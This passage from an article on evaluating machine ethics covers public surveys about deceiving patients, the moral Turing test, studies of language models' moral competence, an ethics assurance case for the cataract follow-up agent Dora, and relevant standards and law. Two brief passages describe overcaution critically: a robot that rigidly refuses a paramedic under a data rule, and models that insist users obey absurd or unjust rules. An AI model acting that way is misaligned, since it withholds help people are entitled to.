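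The 100 members of the public gave their own opinions, while the 22 experts said what each of five ethical theories would imply and could answer "uncertain". When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, the public were significantly less willing to allow deception about the pills than about the game. The experts' answers showed the same difference under every theory except social justice theory. When the adult and the child had each made only one mistake, the difference was significant only under the ethics of care.

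That apparent disagreement between theories about small mistakes could be due to one expert's answers. The p-value was 0.031 for the ethics of care and 0.0625 for Kantian ethics. The exact test for small samples gives 0.031 if six experts treated the two tasks differently and all leaned the same way, and 0.0625 if five did. Chen and colleagues also left out the "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% of the answers about pills and 38% of those about the game.

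Unlike the experts' answers, the public's answers show whether respondents themselves thought the deception was right, but these respondents were online survey workers rather than people who would be taking the pills. Chen and colleagues want to build a robot that can switch between ethical frameworks. Surveys like this could help them predict what each framework would permit, but someone would still have to decide when the robot should switch.

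Carers and patients have more at stake, but they don't agree among themselves either. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 298 caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Caregivers in the three countries shared many ethical concerns but interpreted and ranked them differently. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 50 surgical patients. About 43% were highly willing to have an operation in which the robot controlled the instruments, but only 14% were highly willing if it controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. Patients who accept a robot for one part of an operation may therefore not accept it for another.

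### The moral Turing test

Another approach compares the machine with people, which avoids choosing an ethical theory. Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether an interrogator could tell its conversation from a person's. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted this into a moral Turing test, in which the conversation is about morality. They also considered a version based on actions, in which a judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did, without knowing which is which, and says who acted less morally. The machine passes if the judge doesn't pick it more often than the person.

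Suppose judges compare a care robot with a human carer over 100 falls. If they think the robot acted worse in 45 cases and the carer in 55, the robot passes, even if in one of the 45 it left an unconscious woman on the floor. The result also depends on which carer the researchers chose, because doing better than a careless one proves little.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, object that a test based on imitation is open to deception, poor reasoning and worse moral performance than the system is capable of. They prefer verification, for which designers should make the system transparent and have it represent explicitly how norms lead to its decisions. This is close to the requirement for explicit ethical constraints and is a much better way than imitation to find out whether a robot follows its rules and why.

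Verification doesn't show that the rules are right, though. A robot with a verified data rule will refuse the paramedic every time. If judges in a blind comparison saw a case like this, they would probably notice that the refusal was wrong. It therefore seems sensible to use both methods. The moral Turing test also still has defenders, such as Bohn, who considers a behavioural test of this kind sufficient to show that an artificial intelligence acts morally (*The Moral Turing Test*).

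### Whether language models are morally competent

This dispute has become practical because people often like the moral reasoning of language models. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) gave six models 12 short moral cases from earlier research. They also collected answers from 22 people and chose the best human answer to each case. Then 590 judges compared answers in pairs on criteria such as how well each identified what mattered morally and recognised what information was missing.

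No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any point, and most did better on some. The advantages were small. GPT-4o had the largest advantage in identifying what mattered, which implies that judges preferred its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases that buried the morally important facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. This is closer to what a care robot faces, because it has to pick out the relevant facts about a fall for itself.

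Newer models seem less affected by irrelevant details. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) tested eight and found that they identified substantially the same morally relevant features after researchers made morally irrelevant changes to a case. This is progress, but a model that overlooks the same feature in both versions would also look consistent.

A model may also give good answers by copying moral reasoning it doesn't understand. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and several other researchers called this the facsimile problem in *Nature* in 2026. They recommend tests that try to make the model fail as well as tests that confirm what it can do. UAB, the university of one of the researchers, quotes their view in the paper that proof of moral competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

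Researchers disagree about what such a proof should compare the model with. Kilov and colleagues point out that a program which perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, so agreement with popular moral opinion isn't enough. *MOREBENCH* (2025) uses models' written reasoning to examine how they reach decisions, although it may not match the process that produced the decision. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) objects that comparing models with people treats some people's answers as correct, which works poorly where values reasonably differ. It proposes measuring structural conditions instead, before anyone decides which values the model should have. This avoids favouring one moral view, but a hospital would still have to choose the model's values.

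The philosopher Seth Lazar, who worked on some of these tests, thinks current models probably reason about morality better than the median human. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar also argues that general-purpose agents need moral competence of their own, because they will meet too many kinds of situation for anyone to write and enforce rules covering them all. This counts against explicit constraints. Lazar accepts that restricting what an agent can do would reduce the need for moral competence, but thinks the agent would lose much of its value. The argument seems strong for a robot that does whatever a household asks, and weak for one that only calls for help after a fall or a fire.

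Lazar also distinguishes recognising the right act from being disposed to do it, and says that the tests so far mostly measure recognition. Lazar reports that models trained to obey rules also insist that users obey them, even when the rules are absurd or unjust. This matters if hospitals use language models as judges, as Nakao and Takemoto did in their hospital benchmark, because such a model might be good at detecting that the robot broke its data rule but bad at recognising that the rule should have had an exception.

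### An ethics assurance case for Dora

An assurance case lets people examine a judgement of compliance together with its evidence. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) explains how engineers build one. They state a claim and define its terms, choose how to argue for it and state what that argument depends on, then break the argument into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. Engineers have long used assurance cases for safety, and Burr and Leslie extend them to ethics.

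What a case can show depends on its top-level claim. In *E-LENS* (2025), the claim is that an AI model meets its defined ethical requirements, so the case shows that the model follows its rules but not that its use is acceptable. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) uses a more ambitious claim, that using a system will be ethically acceptable for its intended purpose and in its intended context. "Acceptable" here means that nobody affected could reasonably object.

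They applied it to Dora, an autonomous agent that telephones patients after cataract surgery. The company Ufonia developed Dora, and 12 National Health Service (NHS) trusts had commissioned it by 2023. Dora asks about redness, pain, visual problems, flashing lights and floaters. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes how a fixed algorithm then recommends "Pass" or "Fail" for a clinician to review. Measured against the judgment of an eye specialist who didn't know its recommendations, Dora had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 86%.

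The case uses the four standard principles of medical ethics, with transparency in support. The team worked through them in four workshops:

1. **Doing good.** They listed the benefits to patients, clinicians, hospitals and Ufonia. Patients avoid travelling, clinicians may have more time for difficult work, hospitals save money, and the company makes a profit.
2. **Avoiding harm.** They listed the risks to the same four groups. Dora might miss a complication or understand some accents badly. Trainees might lose the routine calls from which they learn, while experienced clinicians might be left with only the hard cases.
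3. **Respecting autonomy.** This step covered only patients and frontline clinicians. The team asked whether Dora nudges or deceives them, whether it relies on facts they would consider relevant, and whether they can consent and intervene. A patient can hang up. A clinician has little control once Dora is phoning 80 people at the same time.
4. **Transparency.** They looked for the assumptions behind these findings, and for evidence where it existed.
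5. **Justice.** They asked whether the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on autonomy were fairly distributed.

The last step begins with three tests. Nobody may bear risk without any benefit, anyone who bears risk for little benefit must receive compensation, and nobody directly exposed to risk may have their autonomy unduly limited. If the designers can't fix a failure on any of these, the hospital shouldn't use the system. The participants then consider whether the system would entrench existing inequalities, and propose adjustments until nobody wants further changes. This step has no formula for weighing one group's gains against another's risks, and Kaas and colleagues admit that they don't yet know how to compare, say, a patient's health with a clinician's professional skill.

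The most useful finding was that Dora seemed to pass the three tests only on the assumption that its limits on clinicians' autonomy weren't "undue", which the team had left open. Hospitals decide to use Dora, and individual clinicians generally can't refuse it, yet people may hold them responsible if something goes wrong. Neither a trial of Dora's accuracy nor a check of its program would have revealed this. The team suggested that hospitals make clear who is responsible, and that patients be able to choose a human caller or have a number to ring.

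The paper's clinical commentary is enthusiastic about the method. It says that medical training gives clinicians no framework for deciding whether to use an autonomous system, and that knowing a system is effective, affordable, explainable and unbiased does not settle whether to deploy it. The assurance case seemed to fill this gap in a way that resembles how clinicians already weigh treatments. But the commentary comes from the project team, and three of the paper's six authors worked for Ufonia. The team had not yet involved a wider group of frontline clinicians or any patient representatives. Kaas and colleagues could therefore identify objections that clinicians might reasonably raise, but could not say whether clinicians actually held them.

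The claim also holds only for a particular system and place. In one review of British calls, 60% of patients who completed a call no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. In a Dutch study, *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, Dora identified 41% as having no clinical concerns, although it called them after one week rather than the three to four weeks usual in Britain. Dora's developers are planning a trial in which a language model conducts the conversation in several languages, while the fixed algorithm still makes the recommendation. This would help patients who don't speak English, whom Kaas and colleagues thought Dora might disadvantage. But their finding that Dora doesn't misinform anyone was about the earlier system, and a language model can produce statements that nobody has scripted or checked.

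Dora shows that people can examine a system's ethics closely without putting an ethical constraint in its planner. Dora makes few moral choices during a call, and most of the problems the team found concern how hospitals use it. A care robot that decides whether to override a refusal would need the same scrutiny, but the case for using it would also need evidence about how it makes that choice.

### What standards and the law require

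Regulators asked much less of Dora than the assurance case did. In Britain it is a Class I medical device, the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers can generally declare for themselves that they meet the requirements. Most hospitals that use it must also follow two NHS standards for managing clinical risk, one for the manufacturer and one for the hospital. Other standards and laws ask for different things:

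| Standard or law | What it asks for | Type of demand |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000-2021, on ethical concerns in system design | Identify the values at stake, rank them, and turn them into written requirements for the design | Process, with written ethics in the design records |
| IEEE 7001-2021, on transparency | State or measure how transparent a system is to users, bystanders, certifiers, investigators and lawyers | Inspection |
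| BS 8611:2023, on the ethical design of robots | Identify ethical hazards, assess the risks and reduce them | Process, as guidance |
| Medical-device approval | Show that the device performs as intended and that its benefits to patients justify its risks | Outcome, with some process |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Show that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Outcome |

IEEE 7000, a standard from an international engineering association, comes closest to requiring explicit ethical constraints. A company that follows it has to write down ethical requirements and trace them into the design. But the standard doesn't specify which values to use, and the company may meet a requirement by training the system or by changing how people use it. The design records could therefore include a requirement to respect refusals even if the planner has no explicit rule for it.

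IEEE 7001 grades transparency from 0 to 5 for each group of stakeholders, such as users. At the middle levels for users, a robot can explain what it has just done and, one level higher, what it would do in a given situation. A daughter could ask what a care robot would do if her mother refused help. The standard doesn't specify whether the answer is acceptable or which level a care robot must reach. IEEE standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. BS 8611, whose 2023 edition replaced the 2016 one, contains only recommendations.

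The Automated Vehicles Act sets the clearest outcome standard. Ministers must publish safety principles designed to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads become safer overall. This is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted. To count as driving legally, a vehicle must have an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences. The Act doesn't require the vehicle's software to contain the traffic rules in human-readable form.

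*Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) explains why comparing total risk may not be enough. If a system moves risk from some people to others, its makers need to justify the shift explicitly, even if total risk falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful human drivers would kill 100 pedestrians a year, 20 of them children, and automated cars would kill 60, 30 of them children. Total deaths have fallen, but the number of children killed has risen by half. A regulator would discover this only by looking at who was killed as well as how many.

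Menon and Alexander add that people may expect more of designers than of drivers, because an engineer has months to decide what a driver who swerves the wrong way had to decide in a fraction of a second. They think certification for some products, such as cars, should arguably include an explanation of the system's ethical behaviour. Unlike a comparison of crash rates, this would let the public object to the system's priorities before anyone was hurt.

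These standards and laws generally do not require an explicit ethical constraint in the planner, and neither does the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight. A hospital that wants its care robot to have a readable rule about refusals would therefore probably have to include that requirement in the purchase contract and specify who will check it.
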